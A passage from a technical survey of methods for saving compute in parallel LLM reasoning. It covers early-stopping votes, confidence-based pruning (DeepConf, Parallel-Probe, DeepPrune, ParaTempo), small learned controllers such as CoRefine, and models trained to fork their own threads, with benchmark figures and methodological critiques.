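Adaptive-Consistency saves tokens by waiting for each answer before deciding whether to request another, but this makes the critical path much longer. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC) compromises by running threads in batches and stopping when the answers in a batch agree. Zheng and colleagues measured all three arrangements with Qwen3-8B.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Total tokens | Critical path |
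|---|---|---|---|
| 64 threads at once | 68.6% | 1,101,000 | 31,900 |
| One at a time (Adaptive-Consistency) | 68.6% | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| Batches of eight (ESC) | 68.6% | 772,000 | 134,000 |

One-at-a-time sampling used about a third of the tokens, but its critical path was more than 12 times as long. That delay is acceptable for a large overnight job, where the processors can work on other problems in the meantime, but not for someone waiting at a screen.

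A builder can recover some of the time by running threads in batches, without using more samples or tokens than running them one at a time. The 95% rule can't stop before the fourth vote, so the first four threads can run together. If they split 3–1, the earliest possible stop is 6–1, so the next three can run together. After a 2–2 split, the next six can.

Sampling in fixed batches uses more samples than sampling one at a time, because the vote may be settled partway through a batch. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (Dai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a trained replacement for such stopping rules, compares the two methods using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a limit of 32 samples. One-at-a-time sampling took 15.3 samples on average, and so 15.3 rounds. ESC, which samples in batches, averaged 20.3 samples in 4.1 rounds and was 0.4 points less accurate.

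The critical path also overstates the delay in some cases. In the *ParaTempo* tests with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on one processor, ESC lengthened the average critical path by 88% compared with running 16 threads at once, but the measured wait grew by only 22%, probably because smaller batches ran faster per token. ESC used half as many tokens in these tests and lost 1.5 points of accuracy.

To save both tokens and time, a controller has to start many threads together and act on them before they finish, so it must base its decisions on a signal from their unfinished reasoning.

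### Token confidence: DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the model's certainty about its next token. Their method, DeepConf, calculates the confidence of each token from the probabilities P of the k most likely candidates at that position:

confidence = −(1/k) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ)

Confidence is high when one candidate dominates, because the others have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. Three candidates with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a confidence of 3.3, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.2.

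The model's confidence in single tokens fluctuates too much to act on, so DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. It scores each thread by its lowest window because an average over the whole thread can hide one serious breakdown.

1. Sixteen warm-up threads run to completion on the problem, and DeepConf records the lowest window of each.
2. It sets a threshold from these values. The aggressive version, DeepConf-low, uses the 90th percentile, which only the top 10% of warm-up threads exceed. The cautious version, DeepConf-high, uses the 10th percentile.
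3. New threads start, and each one ends as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
4. The completed threads vote, weighted by confidence. Sampling stops when one answer holds 95% of the weight or the number of threads reaches its limit.

Fu and colleagues tested both versions with DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on four mathematics competitions, with a limit of 512 threads. Compared with a plain vote over 512 threads, DeepConf-low used 44% to 85% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points. DeepConf-high used 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.6 points. These figures come from replaying threads from a stored pool of 4,096 for each problem, so they cover token use but not waiting time.

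The accuracy gains came from discarding threads rather than weighting their votes. In tests on completed threads, a vote weighted by average confidence was always within 0.4 points of a plain vote, which fits Althoubi's finding that weighting rarely changes the result. With DeepSeek-8B on the 2025 Harvard-MIT competition (HMMT), keeping only the most confident tenth of threads raised accuracy from 69.6% to as much as 83.9%, depending on which part of each thread the confidence score came from.

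### Agreement across unfinished threads: Parallel-Probe

To count an unfinished thread in a vote, a system can extract a provisional answer from it. Parallel-Probe interrupts every thread at fixed intervals (500 tokens in the tests). It inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "The final answer is", and records what the model writes. The thread then resumes where it was interrupted.

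Each round of probes gives one provisional answer per thread, and the most common is the consensus for that round. After a warm-up period in which nothing happens, two rules apply:

- If the consensus stays the same for a set number of rounds in a row, all threads stop and the system returns that answer.
- If a thread disagrees with the consensus in each of the last k rounds, the system prunes it.

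In the settings Zheng and colleagues examined, the warm-up lasted 12 or 15 rounds, or at least 6,000 tokens, and the system pruned a thread only after it had disagreed for 8 to 12 rounds.

The method works because a majority of threads usually agree long before the last one finishes. On average, the final majority answer was settled at 31% of the longest thread's length. A few very long threads use a large share of the tokens after that point but rarely change the vote.

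The tests used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Compared with a full vote over 64 threads, Parallel-Probe reduced total tokens by 22% to 26% and the critical path by 31% to 36%. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for the smallest model, fell by 1.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and changed by at most 0.1 points for the other two. Parallel-Probe saves far fewer tokens than Adaptive-Consistency and is the better choice only when waiting time matters.

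Without the warm-up, the 0.6-billion-parameter model used 19% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy on the two AIME sets fell from 25.8% to 23.5%, because early majorities are often wrong. Ending each thread as soon as its own answer stopped changing, instead of comparing across threads, lowered accuracy with Qwen3-8B from 68.6% to 63.2%.

### Predicted redundancy: DeepPrune

Parallel-Probe prunes threads that disagree with the rest. *DeepPrune* describes a method that prunes a thread when it is likely to reach the same answer as another, because the second thread would add little.

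The signal comes from a judge, a 4-billion-parameter language model that reads the openings of two threads and predicts whether they will end in the same answer. Wording alone predicts this poorly. A standard measure of text similarity had an AUROC of 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random same-answer pair above a random different-answer pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.66 without special training. The paper reports inconsistent scores for the trained judge, 0.71 in the abstract and 0.87 for the best version in the results table.

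DeepPrune then sorts the threads into clusters. It compares each thread with up to 20 members of every existing cluster and averages the judge's predictions for each cluster. The thread joins the cluster with the highest average if that average exceeds 0.5, and otherwise starts a new one. Up to 20 threads from the largest cluster run to completion and vote. If every cluster contains a single thread, the judge has probably failed, and 32 randomly chosen threads run to completion instead.

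The tests ran DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, starting from 512 threads. In the results table, DeepPrune used 52.5% to 91.6% fewer tokens than a full vote, although the abstract gives 65.7% to 88.5%. Accuracy changed by −3.3 to +10 points. The 10-point increase is three problems out of 30, so it may be luck. The judge also uses compute, so the net saving depends on how much it uses compared with the reasoning model.

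The procedure preserves less variety than its purpose suggests. It ends most of the redundant threads, then excludes the different ones by taking the final vote only from the largest cluster.

### Change of confidence over time: ParaTempo

A thread's provisional answer may seem firm at one probe but change by the next. Zhang and colleagues tested how well different signals predicted whether a thread's leading answer would stay the same over the next five probes. Measures of uncertainty about individual tokens had an AUROC of at most 0.58, compared with 0.71 for confidence in the provisional answer at a single probe.

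ParaTempo improves on the single probe by averaging over time. Every 500 tokens it collects the probabilities of up to 20 candidate answers, and it averages them over the last seven probes to get a distribution g. Temporal confidence is then

C = exp(−H(g)), where H(g) = −Σ g(v) log g(v)

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. C is 1 if all the probability is on one answer and 0.5 if it is split evenly between two. Suppose a thread is certain of the answer 12 at four probes and certain of 15 at the other three. Its confidence at each probe is 1, but its temporal confidence is about 0.5 because its answer changes between probes.

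For the first 15 probes, or 7,500 tokens, all threads run freely. ParaTempo then takes the median of the temporal confidences recorded so far as its pruning threshold and applies four rules:

- Prune a thread whose temporal confidence is below the threshold.
- Retire a thread if its leading answer has held at least 90% of the averaged probability for nine probes in a row. A retired thread stops generating but keeps its vote.
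- Fill the place of a pruned thread by copying the most confident thread's reasoning so far and continuing it with different random choices.
- Stop everything when the votes for one answer, weighted by their probabilities, add up to at least half the number of voting threads.

Unlike in Parallel-Probe, threads don't have to reach the same length before the system can act on any of them.

The ParaTempo tests used 16 threads of up to 16,384 tokens each on AIME 2026, two recent HMMT rounds and GPQA Diamond. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ParaTempo used 30% fewer tokens than a full vote and took 22% less time, but average accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.1%. With GPT-OSS-20B, it used 18% fewer tokens and took 32% less time, but average accuracy fell by almost 4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that accuracy should not fall.

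On HMMT 2025, turning off thread copying cut token use by 13% but lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 70.0%. Copying also makes votes less independent, because a copy inherits any mistake in the reasoning it continues. Agreement between a copy and its original is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two threads that started separately.

*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) supports using confidence as a signal for when to stop a thread. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, confidence in correct threads rose early and stayed high, while incorrect threads ran longer and their confidence fluctuated. A steady answer can still be wrong, and difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since hard problems produce both longer threads and more errors.

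### When the correct threads are in the minority

Pruning threads with a minority answer does no harm if the system takes a plain vote and that answer would have lost anyway. But it can remove a correct answer that more threads would have reached later or that a verifier could have selected.

*DeepPrune* kept one Qwen3-32B thread per cluster and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one surviving thread was correct. Lowering the redundancy threshold makes threads join clusters more easily, so fewer survive. On AIME 2025, lowering it from 0.63 to 0.5 reduced coverage from 96.7% to 70%, a loss of eight problems out of 30, while the accuracy of the usual vote within the largest cluster rose from 83.3% to 90.0%. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the lower threshold and noticed the lost answers only after replacing the vote with a verifier.

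Pruning can also make the final vote less accurate. With Parallel-Probe, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 72.5% to 68.1%, though it rose slightly on AIME 2025. Pruned threads never finish in normal operation. To find the cause of such a drop, a team can let them finish in a test run and count the problems where only they reached the correct answer.

### When confidence is misplaced

Selecting threads by confidence helps only if correct threads have higher confidence than wrong ones on the same problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the most confident tenth of threads, judged by their final 2,048 tokens, raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9%. The same filter lowered the model's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%, while keeping the top 90% left it unchanged. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong reasoning, which they call a key limitation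 of their method.

In the data, accuracy falls as the filter becomes stricter. To look for the cause, a team can sort each problem's finished threads by confidence and check whether the top group is correct more often than the rest. Pooling threads from all problems would be misleading. A model tends to be both confident and correct on easy problems, so confidence can look like a good signal overall even if it can't separate right threads from wrong ones on hard problems.

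### When a threshold does not carry over

The redundancy threshold of 0.5 lost eight answers on AIME 2025 but none on AIME 2024, where coverage was 93.3% at every setting from 0.25 to 0.75. Tuning the threshold on the 2024 problems would therefore not have revealed the risk. Other settings depend on the length of the reasoning. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reports cutting DeepConf's window from 2,048 tokens to 64 because the problems in its tests needed much shorter solutions.

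The clearest evidence comes from the comparison in *ParaTempo*, which ran the earlier methods with 16 threads and newer models. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks used in that comparison.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accuracy | Total tokens | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread | 65.3% | 12,000 | 59.9% | 7,000 |
| Vote over 16 threads | 72.2% | 225,000 | 71.8% | 125,000 |
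| DeepConf-high | 61.4% | 96,000 | 66.1% | 163,000 |
| DeepConf-low | 58.2% | 101,000 | 59.6% | 161,000 |
| Parallel-Probe | 67.2% | 160,000 | 64.2% | 88,000 |
| ParaTempo | 71.1% | 157,000 | 68.0% | 102,000 |

With Qwen3.5, both versions of DeepConf did worse than a single thread while using about eight times the compute. With GPT-OSS-20B, they used more tokens than the vote they were meant to shorten. Fu and colleagues had found little or no loss with up to 512 threads. The strictest filter keeps a tenth of the threads, which leaves dozens of votes from 512 threads but only one or two from 16. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison and may not have found the best settings for the other methods, but a builder who adopts a published default may not have the best settings either.

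Percentile thresholds, as in DeepConf and ParaTempo, adapt to each problem because they rank each thread against the others on that problem. But they still end some threads when all of them are sound, and keep the most confident ones when all have gone wrong.

The 95% rule of Adaptive-Consistency has carried over to newer models better than any of these. Zheng and colleagues and Dai and colleagues used it unchanged on a total of eight pairings of model and sampling limit, mostly with reasoning models released years after the rule. Average accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the full vote. The rule depends only on counts of finished answers, which mean the same thing for every model. It is the safest of these rules for work that can wait.

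Any rule that acts on unfinished threads needs tuning on problems like those it will face. Zheng and colleagues' test method makes this practical. They generated 128 complete threads per problem once, stored the provisional answer at every 500 tokens, and then simulated each rule on the stored data 64 times. A team can do the same with its own problems, try many thresholds with almost no further compute, and then check the chosen one on a second set of problems not used for tuning. If the rule loses much more accuracy on the second set than on the first, the threshold has not generalized.

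## Small learned controllers that sit outside the model

A learned controller is a small network that learns its rule from data, whereas a developer chooses the form and thresholds of a hand-set rule. The reasoning model usually stays unchanged, and the controller is so much smaller that it adds almost no compute or waiting time.

A builder has to choose what inputs the controller gets, what it can do, when it acts, and what signal trains it. The training signal deserves the most care because it defines what counts as a good decision.

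### Predicting the budget before generation

The simplest place for a controller is in front of the model. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict from the question alone how much each additional sample would help. Earlier work measured difficulty by sampling many answers first, which can take more compute than answering the question. Their network instead uses the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that the model already computes when it processes the question (prefill), so the prediction adds almost no compute. In a second version, they fine-tuned the language model itself to make the prediction.

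For mathematics, Damani and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 15,000 training problems and trained the network to predict the share of correct answers for each problem. The network thus learns to estimate p, the chance that one thread succeeds. A program then uses these estimates in the gain formula to divide the threads among the problems.

This procedure needs a batch of problems at once. For questions that arrive one at a time, a builder can sort past problems into bins by predicted difficulty, calculate the best compute budget for each bin, and look up the budget for each new question's bin. The system will use more compute than planned if the new questions are harder than the old ones.

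On mathematics, both versions matched the results of an equal split of threads with 25% to 50% less compute when the average budget was at least eight samples. On competitive programming, they helped most below eight samples, and at high budgets the batch version did worse than an equal split. The model failed on every attempt at half of the programming problems, compared with 5% of the mathematics problems, and small prediction errors on such problems waste a lot of compute.

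Suppose the network predicts a 1% success rate for a hopeless problem. By the gain formula, its 25th thread appears to add 0.0079, slightly more than the 0.0078 from a seventh thread on a problem the model solves half the time. The program therefore runs 25 useless threads on the hopeless problem before it runs a seventh on the other problem. Bins limit this waste because they group hopeless and nearly hopeless problems together and give them the same budget.

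The results for mathematics and programming assume a perfect check on answers, so they measure coverage. On ordinary chat, where a reward model picked the answer, the saving was at most 10%. The training labels also contained errors at first, because the automatic checker rejected answers such as 25/2 where the reference was 12.5. As a result, the network rated easy problems as hard and gave them very few samples.

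### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Dai and colleagues trained a controller that acts after every round of samples, so it can respond to what the threads produce, unlike a budget set in advance. They describe its task as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice depends only on the current state.

- The state consists of seven numbers: the votes for the five most common answers, the total number of samples, and the entropy of the vote counts.
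- The actions are to stop and return the majority answer, or to generate one, two or four more samples in parallel, up to a limit of 32.
- Each round that generates a samples costs λ_lat + λ_comp × a, where λ_lat is the price of a round and λ_comp the price of a sample.
- At the end, the reward is 1 if the majority answer matches the one that a vote over all 32 samples would give, and −1 if it does not.

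In the main experiments, each sample carries a penalty of 0.0075, and agreeing with the full vote scores 2 points more than disagreeing. Taking one more sample before stopping is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement by more than 0.375 percentage points.

The network has four hidden layers of 32 to 64 units and about 9,000 parameters. Dai and colleagues stored 128 answers to each of 200 mathematics questions and drew 32 of them at random for each practice run. They trained the network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on ordinary processors.

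The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Samples | Rounds | Total tokens | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, vote over 32 | 54.8% | 32 | 1 | 227,000 | 13,700 |
| Qwen3-4B, Adaptive-Consistency | 54.8% | 15.3 | 15.3 | 134,000 | 134,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, ESC | 54.4% | 20.3 | 4.1 | 173,000 | 51,700 |
| Qwen3-4B, learned controller | 54.6% | 10.9 | 2.8 | 96,000 | 32,500 |
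| GPT-4.1-nano, vote over 32 | 27.8% | 32 | 1 | 87,000 | 4,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, Adaptive-Consistency | 27.8% | 21.7 | 21.7 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, ESC | 27.5% | 26.7 | 5.3 | 77,000 | 22,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, learned controller | 27.7% | 17.4 | 6.9 | 52,000 | 24,000 |

Across these and two smaller Qwen3 models, the controller used 20% to 31% fewer samples than Adaptive-Consistency and stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote. Its critical path was still two to five times as long as that of 32 threads run in parallel.

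Training the controller doesn't require known correct answers, because the reward depends only on the model's own votes. When Dai and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 53.7% and the number of samples rose to 17.0. The controller's seven inputs contain no information about the question, so it can't distinguish a correct majority from a wrong one, and the correctness label acts as noise. Like Adaptive-Consistency, the controller gives the wrong answer when the majority is wrong.

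The low number of rounds is less reliable than the saving in samples, because the main experiments set λ_lat, the penalty on rounds, to zero. Without that penalty, a controller never loses reward by requesting one sample at a time, since it can then stop after any of them. The trained controllers still requested about four at a time with the Qwen models, but the reward did not encourage this, so their shorter critical path is a by-product of training. With GPT-4.1-nano they requested 2.5 at a time and needed more rounds than ESC. If waiting time matters, the reward should include a penalty on rounds.

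Part of the saving in samples comes from setting Adaptive-Consistency's threshold at 0.95. When Dai and colleagues varied that threshold from 0.6 to 0.99, their controller was only slightly more accurate than Adaptive-Consistency for the same number of samples. They did not test a version of Adaptive-Consistency that groups its samples into batches, which would shorten its critical path.

The controller can also learn to use the limit of 32 samples, which the rule ignores. Suppose that after 28 samples one answer has 12 votes, another has 7, and the other 9 are scattered among different answers. The rule calculates a probability of 0.87 and continues, although the last four samples can't change the winner. A developer could add a check for this to the rule in one line of code.

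### CoRefine: choosing the next step from confidence

Vote counts leave out everything in a thread except its final answer. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, present CoRefine, a controller that works from the model's confidence in its tokens, calculated with the same formula as in DeepConf. CoRefine acts after each complete attempt and has three actions:

- Halt returns the current answer.
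- Rethink gives the model a summary of its earlier work with roughly the last 800 tokens of the attempt, and tells it to look for mistakes.
- Alternative tells the model to try a different method.

An attempt is usually 5,000 to 20,000 tokens long. CoRefine divides it into 16 stretches and averages the confidence in each, so the network's input is 16 numbers. Finer divisions gave worse results, apparently because the noise in single tokens hid the pattern. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position and can detect a dip in confidence wherever it occurs. It has three convolutional layers and a small final network, with about 211,000 parameters in total.

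How confidence changes during an attempt matters because a high average can be misleading. With Qwen3-32B, wrong attempts had higher confidence than correct ones over the first 30% of their length (18.3 against 17.9) but lower confidence over the last 30% (15.8 against 17.0). In correct attempts, confidence rose toward the end with DeepSeek-8B but fell throughout with Qwen3-32B, so Jin and colleagues trained a separate controller for each model.

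The controllers chose the labelled action for 83% to 84% of validation attempts, compared with about 70% for always choosing "halt". The published precision and recall for DeepSeek-8B imply that its controller halted on 97% of correct attempts and about 37% of wrong ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 85% and 15%. These error rates are high for a loop that ends at the first "halt".

Jin and colleagues also report that answers were correct 92.6% of the time when the controller halted with confidence. That figure comes from CoRefine Tree, a parallel version that starts with four attempts and runs two new ones for each attempt it doesn't accept. The figure covers the 94 of 120 problems on which at least half of the attempts received a "halt", so it is weak evidence of how reliable a single decision is.

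The next table compares both versions with a vote over 20 threads, using Qwen3-32B. The changes in tokens and time are for the sequential version.

| Competition | Vote over 20 | CoRefine | CoRefine Tree | Change in tokens | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% | −95% | +38% |
| AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 83.3% | −87% | −43% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 90.7% | 86.7% | 90.6% | −86% | −19% |
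| HMMT 2025 | 61.3% | 64.7% | 66.0% | −62% | +35% |

CoRefine saves much compute, but it took over a third longer than the vote on two of the four competitions because its attempts run one after another. The Tree version used more tokens than the sequential one but was faster than the vote on all four. The paper's headline saving of 190 times is 512 threads divided by an average of 2.7 attempts. A vote over 20 threads is a better comparison, since with DeepSeek-8B it was more accurate than the vote over 512 on three of the four competitions.

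The accuracy figures may be too high because the tests appear to include the training problems. Jin and colleagues say they trained on 30% of the problems and kept the other 70% for evaluation, but their results cover all 30 problems of each competition. The main comparison also lacks a version that draws fresh attempts until the controller accepts one, so it can't separate the benefit of the retry instructions from the benefit of trying again.

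### Labels taken from the controller's own input

To train CoRefine, Jin and colleagues labeled each attempt with the best action to take next. Attempts that match the answer key, about 70% of the data, are labeled "halt". A wrong attempt in a sequence of retries is labeled with the kind of retry that later succeeded. If no retry succeeded, or if the attempt was sampled independently and so had no retries, a hand-written rule labels it "rethink" when confidence declines and "alternative" when confidence fluctuates strongly.

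The controller's only input is that same confidence, so on these attempts it learns to reproduce a formula applied to its own input. A high score may mean only that it has learned the formula. Jin and colleagues raise this circularity objection themselves and offer three answers.

They point out that the answer key alone determines every "halt" label. This is a sound defence of the choice between stopping and continuing, but not of the choice between the two kinds of retry.

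Sequences make up about 40% of the training data. The paper argues that real outcomes in these sequences show which action was right, but they don't show how the alternatives would have turned out. If a model rethinks and then succeeds, a different method might have succeeded too, as might a fresh attempt with no instructions.

Finally, they treat the rule as an initial assumption that real outcomes correct, and argue that the outcomes outweigh the rule as the number of sequences grows. That holds only if the rule-labelled data does not grow too. But the training set mixes the two in a fixed ratio, and a network can easily learn a rule computed from its input.

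Comparing how many problems the network and hand-written rules solve is more useful than checking validation accuracy, which can't settle the question because the validation labels come from the same process. In development tests, a controller with eight rules based on confidence, agreement and the number of attempts scored 83.3%, 80.0%, 80.0% and 63.3% on the four competitions. In a separate set of tests, the basic network scored 83.3%, 80.0%, 70.0% and 60.0%. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but these scores provide no evidence that the network is better.

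Earlier versions of the controller predicted labels accurately but did not make useful decisions. One scored 88% because its inputs included the attempt number and whether the previous attempt had succeeded, which revealed many of the labels. After Jin and colleagues removed these inputs, controllers with 83% to 84% accuracy halted after the first attempt on every problem. Average confidence was 15.7 on first attempts, 12.9 on second attempts and 8 to 9 after that. Because the training data mixed first and later attempts, every first attempt looked unusually confident. Adjusting for the attempt number made the controller retry 7% to 30% of problems but did not improve overall accuracy.

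CoRefine's labels therefore support its use as a stopping signal. They are weak evidence that it can choose the right kind of retry.

### Calibrated estimates for each action

CoRefine's network puts out a choice of action, so a change in the price of compute means training it again. Liang and Kawaguchi keep price and prediction apart. Their controller estimates the chance that each action leads to a correct answer and subtracts the cost at the moment of decision. In the version that samples more threads, it has three actions:

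- Trust returns the answer that the verifier scores highest.
- Fallback returns the majority answer.
- Expand adds threads, moving up a ladder of 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48.

The inputs are the best verifier score, its margin over the second best, the spread of the scores, the share of threads behind the majority answer, the number of threads and the compute already used. For each action, a separate formula, called a confidence head, turns a weighted sum of these into a probability p. The controller takes the action with the highest value of

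score = p − λc − βε

where c is the cost as a share of the largest budget, λ is the price of compute, and ε is a high estimate of the error in p, based on similar past cases. The factor β sets how strongly doubt counts against an action. With λ = 0.02, the full budget costs as much as two percentage points of accuracy. Going from 4 to 8 threads uses about 15% of that budget, so it pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.3 points.

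The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 70% of cases given a 70% probability succeed. If the formula for "expand" overestimates the probability by five points, the controller will keep starting threads that aren't worth the compute. Liang and Kawaguchi correct each formula separately on problems they did not use to fit it. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success from 8.4 to 4.1 points for "expand" and from 6.1 to 2.4 points for "trust".

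| Method | Accuracy minus compute cost | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 32, the best fixed setting | 0.707 | 0.781 |
| Majority vote over 48 | 0.715 | 1.000 |
| Threshold on the verifier's margin | 0.688 | 0.634 |
| Controller without calibration | 0.701 | 0.611 |
| Calibrated controller | 0.714 | 0.586 |
| Calibrated controller with penalty for doubt | 0.715 | 0.547 |

Without calibration, the controller does worse than a fixed vote. With calibration and the penalty, it uses 30% less compute than the vote over 32 and reaches a similar net result. The differences in the middle column are too small to rank the better methods, because half of each value comes from only six AIME 2025 problems in the test set.

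The estimate for "expand" is known to be incomplete because it covers the chance of eventual success but only the compute for the next step, not for any later expansions. Liang and Kawaguchi prove that the controller still picks the best action if twice its largest scoring error is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. Errors are therefore most likely to change the choice when the best actions are close in value, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm.

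They apply the same method to revision, where "expand" means another round of criticism and rewriting. If a draft is correct with probability A, and a revision repairs a wrong draft with probability r and spoils a correct one with probability s, revising is worthwhile when

(1 − A)r − As > λc

After two rounds in their tests, 68.1% of drafts were correct. A third round repaired 10.1% of the wrong drafts but spoiled 5.8% of the correct ones, which lowered the share of correct drafts by 0.7 points (0.319 × 0.101 − 0.681 × 0.058 ≈ −0.007). Stopping after two rounds therefore gave better accuracy and used less compute.

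### Forecasting reward and searching for a strategy

A controller that adds compute in fixed steps can stop too early if the benefit appears only after several more steps. According to Liang and Kawaguchi, Re-FORC (Zabounidis and colleagues, 2026) predicts future reward as a function of additional reasoning tokens and uses the prediction to stop reasoning and allocate compute.

Suppose a thread has a 50% chance of success now, and the forecast is 52% after 1,000 more tokens and 65% after 4,000. If each 1,000 tokens carries a penalty of 3 points, the first 1,000 gain 2 points but incur a 3-point penalty, so a controller that uses only the 1,000-token forecast stops. The full 4,000 gain 15 points with a 12-point penalty, so a controller that uses the whole forecast continues. This decision depends on how accurate the forecast is several thousand tokens ahead, so the forecast's calibration needs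 checking at each distance.

Liang and Kawaguchi mention Re-FORC together with a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In that problem, a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best one. Weitzman gave each box a reserve value, which is the value of the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The searcher should always open the box with the highest reserve value next, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds every remaining reserve value. A reasoning thread can be treated as a box if its result is uncertain and the compute it needs is known.

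A person still has to choose the inputs, actions and reward for all these controllers. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (2026) presents AutoTTS, in which a language model searches for the allocation strategy. The model works on the strategy itself, whereas an orchestrator directs agents on a particular problem. Any such search needs a final test on problems the search hasn't used, because the more strategies it tries on one set, the more likely it is that the best score is due to luck.

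### Choosing between a threshold and a trained controller

A tuned threshold is hard to beat when a system only counts votes. Dai and colleagues' controller was only slightly better than Adaptive-Consistency once they varied Adaptive-Consistency's threshold. The case for training a controller is stronger when the decision depends on several signals. In Liang and Kawaguchi's tests, a threshold on the verifier's margin did clearly worse than a calibrated controller that combined six inputs.

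The controllers differ widely in the data they require.

| Controller | Training data | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 15,000 problems with 128 answers each | Answer key |
| Dai and colleagues | 200 problems with 128 answers each | The model's own majority vote |
| Jin and colleagues | 8,354 or 12,060 attempts, depending on the model, including validation and test data | Answer key, later retries and a confidence rule |
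| Liang and Kawaguchi, more threads | About 30 million tokens | Answer key |

A builder can calculate how many problems a controller must handle before it saves as much compute as its training used. Dai and colleagues generated 25,600 answers to train theirs. With Qwen3-4B, it used 4.4 fewer samples per problem than the 95% rule, so it would reach that point after about 5,800 problems if the answers are of similar length. Liang and Kawaguchi estimate about 14,000 problems for their controller compared with the best fixed vote, and 20,000 for revision.

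Poor labels can cancel the benefit. When Liang and Kawaguchi reversed 20% of the labels used for fitting and calibration, the net result fell from 0.715 to 0.700, below the fixed vote's. A team without reliable answer keys would do better with a signal that doesn't need them, such as agreement with the full vote.

The best evidence of transfer is for controllers that use vote counts. Dai and colleagues trained a controller on answers from Qwen3-0.6B and used it with GPT-4.1-nano on other competitions. They report that it remained competitive, but they show this only as curves, and every test was in mathematics.

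The evidence for confidence is weaker. Jin and colleagues trained a controller on each of four competitions. The controllers averaged 95.4% accuracy on the same competition and 94.6% on the others. Each test set had about 34 attempts, so the difference is less than one attempt. All the attempts came from one model working on competition mathematics.

When Jin and colleagues moved to biology questions with an option to decline, the models were more confident when declining than when answering correctly. A controller that stopped when confidence was high would have accepted the wrong responses. They trained a new controller on 6,560 attempts, which raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 3.4% to 16.3%. That is still below the 20% expected from guessing, and the training attempts came from the same 205 questions as the test.

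Predictors that use hidden states are tied to one model, because another model's hidden states have different meanings and often a different length. Liang and Kawaguchi say that their controller needs refitting and recalibration after any change to the model, the verifier or the prompts. If a team replaces its model every two months, such a controller has to save more compute in that time than its training used. With a break-even point of 14,000 problems, the team would have to run more than 230 problems a day.

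## Models trained to open and close their own threads

A model that generates its own fork and join instructions can divide a problem among threads. It can work in one chain until it reaches separate cases, give each case its own thread, and then continue from the results. A controller outside the model can set how many threads run and when they end, but it can't divide the problem among them.

Ordinary text contains almost no reasoning that forks into parallel threads, so developers have to teach it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the format by imitating worked examples that contain forks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward then shapes when the model uses that format.

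### Adaptive Parallel Reasoning on Countdown

Pan and colleagues call their method, in which parent and child threads share only the spawn and join messages, Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR).

The model had 228 million parameters and was trained only on Countdown. A conventional search program generated its 500,000 worked examples. At each position, the main search had a 10% chance of handing the next steps to child threads. Because the program chose these positions at random, the model could learn from the examples how to start child threads, but not where starting them is worthwhile.

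The researchers left that to reinforcement learning. They used GRPO with five attempts per problem and rewarded correct solutions, but gave no bonus for forking or speed.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| Child threads per problem | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Average tokens per thread | 1,471 | 1,796 |

Total tokens rose by 52.5%. A comparison model that searched in a single chain improved much less with RL, from 57.3% to 60.0%, because its whole search had to fit in one small context window.

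The higher accuracy after RL could mean that the model had learned to search better, or only that it searched more. Pan and colleagues could separate the two because their training examples were labeled with the number of child threads, which let them request a number when they ran the model. With ten threads requested, accuracy was 83.2% before RL and 83.3% after. Requesting ten threads without any RL therefore achieved 7.7 points of the 7.9-point gain.

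When the model chose its tokens more randomly, at a sampling temperature of 1.0, RL raised accuracy with ten threads from 80.1% to 81.9%, so it may have slightly improved the search itself. The trained model matched the ten-thread result with an average of 8.2 threads. Comparing it with the same model fixed at eight threads on every puzzle could show whether it had learned which puzzles need more threads.

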